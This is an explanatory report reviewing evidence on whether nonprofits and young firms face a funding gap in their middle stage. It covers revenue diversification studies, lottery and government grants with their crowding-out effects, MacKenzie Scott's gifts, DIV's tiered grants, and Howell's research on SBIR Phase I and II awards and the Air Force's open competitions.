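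Chikoto and colleagues found no link between concentration and growth in the full sample when they divided revenue into three or four broad streams. When they used seven or 13, the more concentrated nonprofits grew faster, but the effect was small. The charity with a score of 0.54 would grow by about four percentage points less over five years than one with a single stream, while the typical nonprofit in the sample grew by 25%. The link was stronger, and appeared on every measure, among nonprofits that drew mainly on several kinds of donations or several kinds of earned income. Bridgespan's categories are probably closest to the four-stream version, which showed no link in the full sample.

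This study also left out nonprofits that closed, because it needed accounts from both 1998 and 2003. If relying on one source leads some nonprofits to grow quickly and others to collapse, the data would show the growth but not the collapses.

Which revenue source a nonprofit relies on may matter more than how many it has. *Beyond Donations* (2023) examined 5,171 nonprofits that were less than ten years old and had taken in less than $150,000 in at least one year. In health care, private fees made up 30% of revenue at small, young hospital nonprofits and 72% at established ones, and the young ones that shifted toward fees grew faster. In higher education, nonprofits that relied more on private donations grew more slowly, but relying more on tuition and other private fees had no clear benefit. Arts organizations depended mainly on donations at every size, and no source clearly helped them grow.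 This study also covers only nonprofits that survived. A 2021 study by Searing, which it cites, found that small, young nonprofits in financial distress benefited more from diversifying their revenue than from concentrating it.

Hager and Hung reviewed decades of research on revenue diversification in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*. Diversifying helped in some studies, hurt in others and made no difference in the rest, partly because researchers measured financial health differently. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue* shows that the results also depend on which income a nonprofit replaces. A nonprofit that replaces some of its income with donations can expect steadier revenue, but less of it if the donations replace earned income and more if they replace investment income. There is therefore little support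 for advising every nonprofit to diversify its revenue, or every nonprofit to concentrate it.

### Nonprofits that shouldn't grow

Foster and Fine reported that almost all the nonprofit leaders Bridgespan had worked with wanted to extend their organization's reach. The 2024 update says that most nonprofits don't aim to become very big. Both can be true because a program can reach more people without its founders running a larger organization.

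Gugelev and Stern build their main recommendation on this. They think a nonprofit should decide early on its "endgame", the part it means to play in solving a problem once it has shown that its approach works. They describe six:

- Open source: it publishes its method for anyone to use, as Alcoholics Anonymous does.
- Replication: other organizations deliver its program, and it trains or certifies them.
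- Government adoption: the state takes the program over, as American public schools did with kindergartens that charities had started.
- Commercial adoption: companies take it over once a nonprofit has shown that it can make money, as banks did with part of microfinance.
- Mission achievement: it reaches its goal and closes.
- Sustained service: it goes on providing something that neither governments nor companies will.

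Only sustained service requires a budget that keeps rising. In the other cases, the budget should level off or fall after the organization has proved its program.

The case of mothers2mothers, which works to stop women from passing HIV to their children, shows why handing over a program can make sense. At one point it ran 800 sites and reached about 15% of the world's 1.2 million pregnant women with HIV. To reach all of them, it would have had to increase its budget sixfold, to more than $120 million a year. In 2010 it decided to persuade governments to adopt its program instead, and to help local organizations copy it.

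If many nonprofits are in this position, the lack of large ones is not a worry, just as it is not a worry that few large research laboratories also run hospitals. Bradach and Kim welcomed the growing number of big nonprofits but thought it unproven that expanding an organization expands its impact.

But endgames can't explain the whole chasm. When mothers2mothers changed course, its budget was $20 million (a sixth of $120 million), so it had already passed full scale. Gugelev and Stern say that a nonprofit needs a minimum size to develop its program, and they urge funders to fill the chasm so that more nonprofits can reach that size. Handing a program to a government also doesn't remove the need for money, because the government has to find the $120 million or do the work more cheaply.

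It is also hard to tell a nonprofit that prefers to stay small from one that has given up on growing. Gugelev and Stern recommend endgames partly because they think money for growth will remain scarce, and a founder who has failed to raise $5 million may well decide that replication was the better plan anyway. It would be more informative to see what these organizations do when a funder offers them enough money to expand.

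## What happens to nonprofits that do get large grants?

To test whether nonprofits lack money, it is better to track those that win large grants than to count how many grow large. Tracking them also shows whether their income falls back as soon as the grant ends. If it does, the grant paid for a project but didn't carry them through the middle stage.

### Winners and losers at a UK lottery fund

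The UK National Lottery gives part of its ticket sales to good causes. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) studies 5,071 applications that the Lottery's largest grant program for charities decided on between 2002 and early 2006. Charities could ask for £60,000 or more over up to three years. About 61% of applicants won grants, which averaged about £151,000. Most applicants wanted the money for something new, such as a volunteer bureau.

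Assessors scored each application on seven criteria, but committees made the final decisions and often funded one application while rejecting another with a higher score. Because there was no fixed cut-off, Andreoni and colleagues couldn't use regression discontinuity. They instead compared how winners' and losers' incomes changed after the decision, then repeated the comparison using only close cases, which were applications that scored above the weakest winner and below the strongest loser at the same meeting. Winners' and losers' incomes had followed similar trends before the decision, which makes the comparison more credible, but a committee may still have known something about a charity's prospects that the scores didn't capture.

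A grant can also change how much a charity gets from everyone else. Andreoni and colleagues split the effect of an extra pound of grant, *G*, on a charity's total income, *Y*, into several channels:

d*Y*/d*G* = 1 + ∂*D*/∂*G* + (∂*D*/∂*F*)(∂*F*/∂*G*) + …

The 1 is the grant itself. *D* is donations, and the second term is the donors' direct response to the grant. They may give less because the charity seems to need less, or more because they take the grant as a sign that someone has checked the charity. *F* is spending on fundraising, and the third term is the change in donations that results when the charity raises or cuts that spending. The dots stand for two similar pairs of terms, one for government grants and one for grants from other foundations.

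Suppose a charity wins £100,000 and its donors respond by giving £5,000 less. The charity also cuts its fundraising by £4,000, and since each pound of fundraising used to bring in £5, it loses another £20,000. A foundation, impressed by the grant, gives an extra £10,000. Total income rises by £85,000, or 85p per pound of grant, which means some crowding out. A rise of more than £1 per pound would mean crowding in. The charities' accounts were too patchy to separate these effects, so Andreoni and colleagues could estimate only the total.

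The effect on income depended heavily on a charity's size:

| Charity's annual income | Typical income of winners before the grant | Typical grant | Average effect on yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000–£100,000 | £54,000 | £120,000 | +50% |
| £100,000–£1 million | £279,000 | £140,000 | +20% |
| £1 million–£5 million | £2.1 million | £166,000 | +4% (could be zero) |
| £5 million or more | £26.6 million | £140,000 | −4% (could be zero) |

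We can learn very little from the last two rows. A £166,000 grant paid over three years would add less than 3% a year to the income of a £2.1 million charity if all other income stayed the same. The estimate of 4% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it is consistent with both complete crowding out and substantial crowding in.

For the two smaller groups, Andreoni and colleagues also estimated how much total income rose per pound of grant. The ranges below are 95% margins of error, calculated from their standard errors:

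| Charity's annual income | Applicants compared | Extra income per £1 over three years | Extra income per £1 over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000–£100,000 | All | £0.88 (± 0.17) | £1.01 (± 0.29) |
| £10,000–£100,000 | Close cases | £0.87 (± 0.21) | £0.97 (± 0.40) |
| £100,000–£1 million | All | £0.93 (± 0.36) | £1.64 (± 0.72) |
| £100,000–£1 million | Close cases | £0.48 (± 0.41) | £1.11 (± 0.90) |

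Among the smallest charities, each pound of grant money raised income by about a pound, so losers seem to have found little money to replace the grants they missed. But the gain came almost entirely in the first three years, while the lottery was paying the grants. After that, the winners' incomes were only slightly higher than the losers', and the difference could be due to chance.

Charities with incomes of £100,000 to £1 million may have gained more than the grant itself, but the evidence for this crowding in is weak. The theory of seed money predicts it if a grant lets a charity start something that other donors will then support. The estimated gain of £1.64 for each £1 granted is statistically distinguishable from £1 only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and about a third of it comes from the fifth year alone. In the close cases the estimate falls to £1.11, and the margin of error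 is wide enough to include both 21p and £2. Over the first three years, those cases show crowding out. A second way of picking out close cases, which compared low-scoring winners with high-scoring losers from different meetings, gave £1.50 with an even wider margin.

Grants may also have helped charities survive. Andreoni and colleagues found that winners were about 27% less likely than losers to stop filing accounts in any given period, after adjusting for differences such as size and type of work. Without those adjustments, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. A charity may also stop filing for reasons other than closing.

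### Charities that raise less after a grant

An earlier study of US charities, Andreoni and Payne's *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), found much more crowding out. They used the 1985 to 2002 tax returns of 8,062 charities, mostly in human services, housing and community work. They estimated that an extra $1,000 in government grants reduced private donations by $757, with a margin of error of about $580. The working paper's estimate of about 72% is also cited.

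Most of the drop in donations came from charities cutting their fundraising, rather than from donors reacting to the grant. A charity that received $1,000 spent $141 less on fundraising. Each dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, so the cut cost it roughly $800 in donations. Donors' direct response made up about $40 of that. Including what it saved on fundraising, the charity had only $384 more to spend on its work.

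A simple comparison of grants and donations in the same data shows no crowding out. But an event such as a hurricane can increase both a charity's grants and its donations, which would hide any crowding out. Andreoni and Payne therefore used only the changes in grants that they could predict from the seniority of each state's members of Congress. Their result depends on the assumption that this seniority affects donations only through grants.

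The British and American results can both be right. The US study left out charities that never reported any fundraising costs, and those it included spent an average of $91,000 a year on fundraising. A British charity with a total income of £54,000 must have spent far less, so it had less fundraising to cut. The lottery also paid mostly for new and separate projects, which a charity might never have asked its usual donors to fund. A government grant toward existing work makes it easier to stop asking donors for money. Andreoni and colleagues had no usable data on fundraising, so they couldn't test these explanations.

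The results are also closer than they look. If a charity's other income didn't change, the US estimate implies that each grant dollar raised total income by 24 cents, with a range from a 34-cent loss to an 82-cent gain. The results for the close cases among British charities with incomes of £100,000 to £1 million fall partly within that range.

How a funder should respond to crowding out depends on whether donors or charities cause it. Andreoni and Payne suggest requiring charities to match part of a government grant with new donations. This could work if charities are choosing to raise less, but not if donors are unwilling to give. Reduced fundraising is also a problem with growth capital, because a nonprofit that lets its fundraising lapse during a large grant will have fewer supporters when the grant ends.

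### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

The lottery's grants were too small to show what happens when a nonprofit with a budget of several million dollars gets most of a year's budget at once. MacKenzie Scott, the novelist and former wife of Amazon's founder, has made many gifts of that size. She has given to more than 2,000 organizations and let them spend the money on anything, at any time.

The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research nonprofit, studied the results for three years. Its final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), draws on a survey of organizations that Scott had chosen through private research, without an application. Leaders of 813 organizations replied, or 43% of those invited. The typical respondent had 50 employees, a budget of about $7 million and a gift of $5 million. The median gift equaled 77% of the previous year's budget. By comparison,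 the median grant from larger foundations is $123,000. Many recipients had budgets in the range where Gugelev and Stern saw the social capital chasm, although not all were young.

Foundation leaders worried most about a "financial cliff", where an organization uses a large gift to expand and can't cover its new costs once the money runs out. In a separate survey, 62% of them named this as a drawback of Scott's approach. But only 7% of recipients expected a lot of difficulty covering the costs of what the gift had started, while 21% expected some and more than half expected little or none.

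These are mostly forecasts, because few organizations had reached the point where a cliff would appear. Organizations that received gifts in 2020 had typically spent 60% of the money by mid-2024, and 2021 recipients had spent 40%. About two-thirds hired staff with the money, but typically only two people. Many also chose uses that create few new costs, such as building reserves. An organization that saves most of its gift avoids the cliff but also grows less.

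Tax returns show, however, that two years after the gift, the median recipient had increased its spending by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% for similar nonprofits that didn't get one. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues matched the two groups by budget, field and sources of revenue. But Scott's team had looked for stable finances, a good track record and experienced leaders, so her recipients might have grown faster anyway.

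The gifts don't seem to have led recipients to neglect fundraising, unlike the grants in the US panel. Recipients' spending on fundraising rose by about 40% in two years, while the comparison group's stayed roughly flat. Half of the leaders said the gift had made fundraising easier, and 13% said harder. Some of the benefit may be a certification effect, since 61% had used the gift to show other funders they were credible. Only 7% said a funder had told them it was stopping its support because of the gift. Even so, leaders most often reported that unrestricted foundation grants made up the same share of their budget as before.

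The favorable answers warrant some caution. Recipients may hesitate to criticize a donor who is still giving, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy has since reported on another $7 billion in gifts from Scott. The center also received $10 million from her, though other donors paid for the study.

The study also can't show whether Scott's money filled a funding gap. Organizations with budgets under $2.8 million were no more worried about a cliff than larger ones, but worry doesn't measure how much good the money did. We would need to know whether a dollar achieved more at a nonprofit with a $5 million budget than at one with $500,000 or $50 million.

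### Pooled growth capital

Scott let each recipient decide whether to expand. The Edna McConnell Clark Foundation, a New York funder of youth programs, instead asked donors to pay for expansion directly. In 2007 it began a joint campaign to raise growth capital for three nonprofits: Youth Villages, Citizen Schools and the Nurse-Family Partnership. The foundation and its partners committed about $120 million. The donors backed a shared plan for each organization, so no donor had to worry that the others would leave the plan half funded.

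After a campaign like this, someone still has to pay for the larger service. Youth Villages could rely on state governments. In 2010 Congress created a national program to fund home visits, which helped the Nurse-Family Partnership, an organization that arranges for nurses to visit first-time mothers with low incomes. The foundation picked organizations it already considered promising, so their later growth doesn't show how much the campaign contributed.

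### Grants that rise with the evidence

Few funders can tell in advance which organizations deserve tens of millions of dollars. Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) dealt with this by starting with small grants. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) set it up in 2010 to fund new ways of helping people in poor countries, and it was open to nonprofits, companies and researchers. Unlike the Shell Foundation, which set milestones for each company individually, DIV had standard funding tiers and required better evidence from applicants who wanted more money.

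The program is now an independent nonprofit, and the DIV Fund's *Request For Proposals* gives its current rules. The older limits come from a USAID fact sheet (2024) and, for the top tier, from energypedia's *Financing Source*.

| Tier | What an applicant needs | Maximum at USAID | Usual maximum now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Pilot | A prototype and a good argument that it will help | $200,000 | $200,000 |
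| 2: Test | A successful pilot and a plan for a rigorous test of its impact or its market | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| 3: Move to scale | Rigorous evidence that it works and is worth its cost, or that customers will pay for it | $15 million | $1.5 million |

Applicants to the DIV Fund can skip a tier if they already have the evidence. Even for a pilot, they must explain who might eventually pay for the innovation at scale. This should reduce the risk of funding more successful pilots than anyone will later support, although the fund doesn't yet require a commitment from that funder at the pilot stage.

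Michael Kremer, the Nobel-winning economist who helped found DIV, and three colleagues estimated the returns on its first 43 awards, which went to 41 innovations and cost $16 million including administration (described in Kremer 2023, *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*). Most results were hard to value, so they added up the benefits of five successful innovations and counted the others as worth nothing. The five had produced $281 million in net benefits by 2019, or at least $17 for each dollar DIV had spent on all 41.

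Cheap reading glasses were one of the five. DIV gave $430,000, and the organization behind them went on to distribute 6.8 million pairs in 43 countries. A trial had found that glasses raised tea pickers' productivity by 22%, but Kremer and his colleagues assumed a gain of only 11%. DIV had supplied 5% of the money for developing the innovation, so they credited DIV with 5% of the benefits, or $31.8 million.

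Kremer acknowledges that this method doesn't show what would have happened without DIV. DIV's money made no difference if another funder would have supplied the 5%, but DIV deserves much more than 5% of the credit if the project would have collapsed without it. The $17 is therefore a lower bound on the benefits per dollar of projects DIV helped to fund, but not necessarily on the benefits it caused. Still, if 94% of the benefits credited to DIV would have happened anyway, it would have broken even.

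The estimate has also changed. USAID's *DIV 10 Year Look Back Report* cites a 2019 version that put the return at 5 to 1. Kremer is DIV's scientific director and helped develop some of the innovations, so he is not a neutral judge.

His figures by tier are more useful for judging whether money is especially scarce in the middle:

| Tier | Awards | Total value | Share that reached over 1 million people | People reached per dollar |
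|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 24 | $2.4 million | 17% | 8.3 |
| Test | 18 | $9.6 million | 25% | 8.1 |
| Move to scale | 1 | $7.4 million | 100% | 0.3 |

(Kremer lists 3.3 people per dollar for the last row, but 2.2 million people for $7.4 million works out to 0.3.)

Grants for tests reached about as many people per dollar as grants for pilots. If money had been much scarcer after the pilot, we might expect tests to reach more people per dollar. The comparison is crude, because reaching someone with a road safety message is worth less than curing them of tuberculosis, and later funders also helped successful pilots to grow. The top tier had only one award, for water treatment dispensers, so we can learn almost nothing from it about grants of that size. Still, these figures don't support reserving money for the middle stage.

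NYU Abu Dhabi's *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021), which summarizes the study, reports that innovations were more likely to spread if they were cheap and if an existing company or government distributed them. An innovator who finds such a partner may avoid much of the cost of growing, so the findings don't suggest that every innovator needs to build a large organization.

### When the funder disappears

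DIV's own funding was insecure despite its record. By 2022 it had made 252 awards, worth $172 million, from 11,762 applications, according to USAID (2022). It closed in early 2025, after the Trump administration ordered work on foreign aid to stop. DIV had a $65 million portfolio at the time, according to ImpactAlpha's *Open Road raises $14 million to bridge funding gaps*. Open Road raised the $14 million to lend to grantees while they waited for the government to pay what it owed them, but expected that it would have to turn most of the loans into grants.

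Paying a grant in stages creates financing risk, because even a successful grantee depends on the funder surviving to make the later payments. Scott's recipients didn't face this risk with her gifts, since they could put the unspent money in their own reserves.

Former leaders of the program restarted it in February 2026 as the DIV Fund, with $48 million from two private donors (Fortune, 2026). Of this, $45 million came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to the DIV Fund's *One of America’s best foreign aid programs is back from the dead* (2026). The fund no longer depends on one government, but it relies almost entirely on one philanthropic donor. Three awards at the old maximum of $15 million would use up nearly all its money. The top tier is now a tenth of its former size, so innovations that pass every test will need another large funder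 sooner.

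## Is there a valley of death in technology, and does SBIR carry firms across it?

At the stage where Branscomb and Auerswald placed the valley of death, the inventor understands the science but often not the market, while investors usually understand the market but not the science. Branscomb and Auerswald found that most of the money for this stage came from angel investors, established companies and the federal government, not venture capitalists.

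The valley of death and the alternative image, the Darwinian Sea, imply different effects from grants. If most ventures fail because their rivals are better, as in the Darwinian Sea, money for a borderline venture should make little lasting difference. It should make a large difference if good ventures fail because they can't raise money, as in the valley. SBIR allows a test at two neighboring stages, because officials rank the applicants for each and fund only those at the top. Small first grants matter a great deal to young energy firms. There is much less evidence that the larger second grants do, although they come closer to where the valley is supposed to be.

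### How SBIR pays for a project

Federal agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on research and development outside their own laboratories must reserve 3.2% of that money for SBIR. Eleven agencies run SBIR programs, and they awarded $4.4 billion in fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Applicants must be American-owned businesses with fewer than 500 employees.

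Phase I work lasts about nine months. Firms that win a Phase I award can apply for Phase II, which pays for a larger or later-stage demonstration over two years. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, reports that the department's Phase I awards grew from $50,000 in 1983 to $150,000 in 2013 and $200,000 in 2019. Phase II awards grew from $500,000 to $1.1 million. The government takes no shares in the firm and normally asks for no matching money, but an application can occupy one or two employees for two months.

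In Phase III, after SBIR funding ends, the Department of Defense often buys the technology. The Department of Energy doesn't, so energy firms need private customers and investors. The National Academies, which have reviewed SBIR for Congress, also found that the paths from research to use differ by agency. Raising venture capital is therefore a better measure of success for energy firms than for defense firms, which may need only a contract.

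### Near-winners and near-losers at the Department of Energy

Early studies of SBIR disagreed. In 2000, Josh Lerner found that the program's first winners had grown faster than similar firms, while Scott Wallsten found that the awards had crowded out private money. Both studies faced the problem that officials may pick firms that would have done well anyway.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) gets around this by using the Department of Energy's confidential rankings of its applicants. Each competition covers a narrow topic, such as desalinating water with solar power, and attracts about ten firms. Outside experts review the proposals and program officials rank them. A separate office then decides how many to fund, usually one or two, and the officials don't know that number when they rank the proposals. Before the award, firms just above and just below the cut-off had similar ages, patents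 and records of raising venture capital.

Her regression discontinuity estimates the effect of an award from an equation of this form:

*Y* = *τA* + *f*(*R*) + *βX* + *c*

*Y* is 1 if a firm later raised venture capital and 0 if it didn't. *A* is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, *R* is the firm's rank relative to the cut-off, *X* is its earlier record, and *c* accounts for differences between competitions. Suppose firms just above the cut-off are 11 percentage points more likely to raise venture capital than firms just below it, and one step in rank normally adds one point. The effect of the award, *τ*, is then the remaining 10 points.

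Howell found that a Phase I award roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital. Her 2014 draft gives the figures in more detail:

| Later outcome | Without a Phase I award | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Raised venture capital | 10% | 19% |
| Earned revenue | 52% | 63% |
| Sold to another company or listed on the stock market | 4% | 7.5% |

Winners also filed for about 2.7 times as many patents in the next three years.

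The result for venture capital is the most solid. More than two-thirds of the gain came within two years, and in Howell's main estimates it stayed between 7 and 12 percentage points however many ranks around the cut-off she included. The patent ratio drops to about 1.6 when she leaves out firms' earlier records, and that smaller result could more easily be due to chance. She couldn't date firms' first revenue, so some may have earned it before they applied. The effect on sales and listings is also fragile, because it doesn't appear among firms two places above the cut-off.

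She found no clear effect on firms' survival in 2014 or 2019, but her summary of her research, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, includes survival among the benefits.

For the 2019 report, Howell matched applicants to US Census Bureau records. Phase I winners had about 19% more employees, or nearly seven extra people per firm, and 15% more revenue than they would have had without the award. A grant of $150,000 can't pay seven people for long, so the winners must have found other money.

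The awards helped most where firms probably had the most trouble raising money. A Phase I award raised the chance of getting venture capital by 17 percentage points for firms up to two years old and by 9 points for older ones. The gain was 18 points in newer technologies such as solar and wind, compared with 7 in more established ones such as oil, gas and coal. The awards also helped more when venture capitalists were making fewer deals, as the theory of financing risk predicts. These comparisons are less reliable than the main one, because solar firms differ from coal firms in other ways besides access to money.

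Awards had a larger effect in cities with plenty of venture capital, which is surprising because money should be easier to find there. Perhaps a good test result helps a firm most when there are investors nearby to see it. That might also be why accelerators helped ventures raise equity in rich countries but not in emerging markets.

Howell found no clear evidence that winners took investment away from losers. Venture capitalists tend to invest close to home, so if this were happening, the gap between winners and losers should be wider when both come from the same city. It was only slightly wider, and the difference could be due to chance. Howell could not test whether the awards took investment from firms that never applied, or whether they raised total investment in clean energy.

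The officials' rankings didn't predict which firms would later do well, so the losers were about as promising as the winners. Yet the losers were only about half as likely to raise venture capital. This is hard to reconcile with a Darwinian Sea in which the fittest survive, and it is good evidence that firms were short of money at Phase I.

But investors had reasons to stay away. Howell considered a hypothetical investor who put up as much money as all the grants combined and wanted a 30% annual return. Even counting the company sales and stock market listings she expected in later years, this investor would have needed a 46% stake in every winning firm. Few founders could give up that much for such small sums and still have a reason to work hard. This looks like the funding shortage that low appropriability causes. If the shortage eases once a test succeeds, firms struggle to raise money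 at the start but don't face a valley of death afterward.

### Money or a seal of approval

Howell used a simple model to separate a certification effect from the benefit of a working prototype. An investor hears a pitch and knows that pitches are unreliable, so she gives it only some weight:

estimated quality = (1 − *α*) × average quality + *α* × quality suggested by the pitch

The weight *α* is *σ*²ₜ / (*σ*²ₜ + *σ*²ₑ), where *σ*²ₜ measures how much firms truly differ and *σ*²ₑ measures the error in a pitch. If the average firm scores 50 out of 100, a pitch suggests a score of 80 and the weight is 0.25, the investor's estimate is 57.5. If a working prototype makes the evidence more reliable and raises the weight to 0.75, the estimate rises to 72.5. A certificate of quality instead raises the average the investor assumes for winners. If that average rises to 60 and the weight stays at 0.25,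 the estimate for the same pitch is 65.

If the award works by certifying firms, it should help every winner, whereas if it works by paying for a prototype, it should help good firms and expose bad ones. The rankings are evidence against certification. In competitions with one award, the firm ranked first was much more likely to raise venture capital than the firm ranked second. In competitions with two awards, the top two firms did equally well, and the gap was between second and third. A firm's chances depended on whether it won, not on its rank, so an investor who knew this would learn nothing about the firm from the award.

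Nearly all of the 30 or so investors Howell interviewed agreed. Matthew Nordan, then at the venture capital firm Venrock, told her that "SBIRs have no signal value" and that he cared about an award only if the money gave a company time to prove its concept. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won a Phase I award in May 2011 to test its generator and moorings. It raised $1.6 million that November, and its chief executive credited the test results, not the government's approval. Investors might still trust a government award when they shouldn't, and Howell acknowledges that she can't rule out certification.

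A European program, the SME Instrument, provides a more direct test. It offered small firms €50,000 for a feasibility study and between €500,000 and €2.5 million to bring an invention to market. Some applicants whose proposals were good enough, but for whom there was no money, got a quality stamp instead, which had no effect on its own. Santoleri and colleagues found that the grants had strong effects on investment and patenting, and attributed them to the money rather than to certification (cited in Howell, Rathje and colleagues 2024, *Opening up Military Innovation*).

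### The larger grant that changed little

Howell found that a Phase II award of $1 million had no measurable effect on a firm's venture capital, revenue, survival or chance of being sold or going public. If money became scarcer after a successful test, Phase II should have helped firms even more than the $150,000 Phase I award did.

In the 2019 report, Phase II did double a firm's patents (weighted by how often later patents cited them), but Phase I multiplied them by about 2.5 and cost less than a sixth as much per award. In 2012 the two energy offices Howell studied spent $38 million on 257 Phase I awards and $112 million on 111 Phase II awards. She calculates that the Phase II money could have paid for about 750 more Phase I awards. She doesn't recommend moving the money, partly because many firms may apply for Phase I only for the chance of Phase II.

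About 37% of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II, and they were often the more successful ones:

| What the Phase I winner did | Raised venture capital within two years of Phase I |
|---|---|
| Did not apply for Phase II | 19% |
| Applied and lost | 9% |
| Applied and won | 8% |

Phase II money typically arrives almost two years after Phase I, so these figures show who applied, not what the money did. Drawing on interviews with firms and officials, Howell gives four reasons why firms didn't apply for Phase II. Some had sold more than half of their shares to investors, which made them ineligible. Others had changed their business strategy, or had raised enough money that another long application wasn't worth the trouble. For the rest, the Phase I research may have failed, leaving nothing to develop.

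Phase II therefore went largely to firms that hadn't found an investor. That limits how far the result applies to firms in general, but it doesn't explain why the awards did so little for the firms that applied. Those firms may have been poor prospects. Some may also have been building the kind of business that venture capitalists rarely fund, in which case not raising venture capital doesn't show that Phase II failed them.

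The estimates are also too imprecise to show that Phase II had no effect. Howell had only 919 Phase II applications. At the top of the margin of error, an award could have raised the chance of venture capital by 12 percentage points, which is more than Phase I did, though still much less per dollar. Given the standard errors in the 2019 report, the effect on employment could be anything from a 25% loss to a 60% gain. The revenue estimate is more informative because it rules out a gain above about 4%, whereas Phase I raised revenue by about 20% on the same measure.

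That is evidence against a valley between Phase I and Phase II, at least for energy firms that suit venture capitalists, because many found private money after one small grant. But about four in five Phase I winners never raised venture capital. Some of them may have had good technology that would take too long to pay off, and averages across all applicants can't show how those firms did.

Research on another energy program had a similar result. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the Department of Energy, funds riskier work than most government programs do. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared startups in the agency's first group of awardees with other clean-energy startups. The ARPA-E startups patented about twice as fast after the award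 but had no clear business advantage. This is weaker evidence than Howell's comparison at the cut-off, because the group was small and the agency chose which startups were in it. Still, it suggests that funding more research doesn't by itself produce a firm that investors or customers want.

### Letting firms propose what to build

The Air Force traditionally tells SBIR applicants exactly what it wants, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need. An open Phase I award was worth about $50,000 and lasted three months, compared with $150,000 and nine months for a conventional one.

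Howell and colleagues compared firms just above and below the cut-off in both kinds of competition. Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, using the same criteria for both. The main sample consists of 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. By January 2023 the results were very different:

| Outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
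|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 percentage points | No gain |
| Venture capital | +12 points | No gain |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | No gain |
| Further SBIR awards | No effect | More likely |

An open award therefore achieved more with a third of the money. The gains are large compared with the sample averages: about 17% of firms won a military contract outside SBIR and 7% raised venture capital. Conventional awards had no such benefits before 2018 either, so the open competitions can't have caused their failure by drawing away the best firms.

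The open competitions attracted younger firms, and more of them were from places like Silicon Valley, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. Open awards also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions. When a conventional topic was less specific, winning an award did lead to more patents.

Howell and colleagues think the open awards work by putting firms in touch with a very large customer. A firm with a civilian product uses the award to find someone in the Air Force who might buy a military version, then shows investors that interest. This is closer to certification than anything in the energy data, although investors learn that there may be demand, not that officials consider the firm good. If this is right, these firms were short of money because they lacked a customer.

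Anduril, which makes military drones and software, is the best-known example. Its first federal contract was an open SBIR award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts. But it had venture capital and presumably didn't need the Air Force's money to survive. The award was probably more useful as a way into a market that a few contractors had long dominated.

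Conventional awards did nothing at the Air Force, which is puzzling because the Department of Energy's competitions also have set topics. Howell and colleagues point out that the energy topics are less narrow and more winners are new. In 2019, about half of the Department of Energy's winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with about a quarter at the Department of Defense.

### Firms that win again and again

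Critics use the term "SBIR mills" for firms that live on repeated awards without selling much to anyone else. Most applicants don't fit this description. In the energy data, 71% of firms applied only once, but seven applied more than 50 times each.

The evidence mostly supports the critics. Howell found that the effect of a Department of Energy award on a firm's patents shrank by about 20% with each earlier award the firm had won from the department. At the Air Force, the only reliable effect of a conventional award was more SBIR awards. Howell's summary for the NBER adds that, at both agencies, awards to larger firms that win many of them seem to crowd out private investment. Senator Joni Ernst also complained, when she introduced the 2026 renewal of the program, that it had favored a few large companies over truly small ones, according to the Congressional Record's *Small Business Innovation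 and Economic Security Act* (2026).

The firms have a reasonable defense. An agency that needs a particular coating may get good value from a specialized laboratory even if the laboratory never grows, and may hire it again because it did good work. Department of Energy officials did give higher rankings to firms with many earlier awards. The amount of venture capital raised is a poor measure of such a firm, and patents may be too, if the work is useful only to the government.

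SBTC (2022), a trade group for small technology firms, called the traditional program successful and objected that neither an earlier version of the Air Force study nor the Air Force's own impact report had compared the new approach with the traditional one. The 2024 version of the study compares the new approach with conventional competitions held in the same years. Its main sample excludes previous winners, the firms in dispute, but Howell and colleagues report that the results hold when they include all applicants. One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success.

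Military contracts are a fairer measure than venture capital for these laboratories, because the Air Force can't use an SBIR invention without a contract from outside the program. Conventional awards didn't lead to more of these contracts either. The best remaining argument for the firms is that some sell their work through a large defense contractor, and such subcontracts may not show up in the data.

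Congress compromised by requiring each agency to limit how many proposals a firm can submit, starting in fiscal year 2027, but letting the agency choose the number and whether it applies per year, per call for proposals or per topic. A per-topic limit would hardly affect a firm that applies to 50 different topics, while a strict yearly limit would greatly reduce the number of proposals it could submit, even when it was the best firm for the job.

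### Awards of up to $30 million

SBIR's legal authority expired on September 30, 2025, and agencies stopped making new awards. President Trump signed a law renewing it on April 13, 2026, more than six months later. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) reports that the lapse largely tied up billions of dollars. Agencies may use leftover money from 2026 in the following year, but a small firm that had finished Phase I in October still had to pay its staff through the winter, a financing risk unrelated to its technology.

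The law also creates "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million for firms that have had a Phase II award. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) describes them as another attempt to help contractors through the valley of death between a prototype and Phase III, after two smaller efforts at the Air Force. The move from prototype to Phase III comes later than anything Howell measured in energy.

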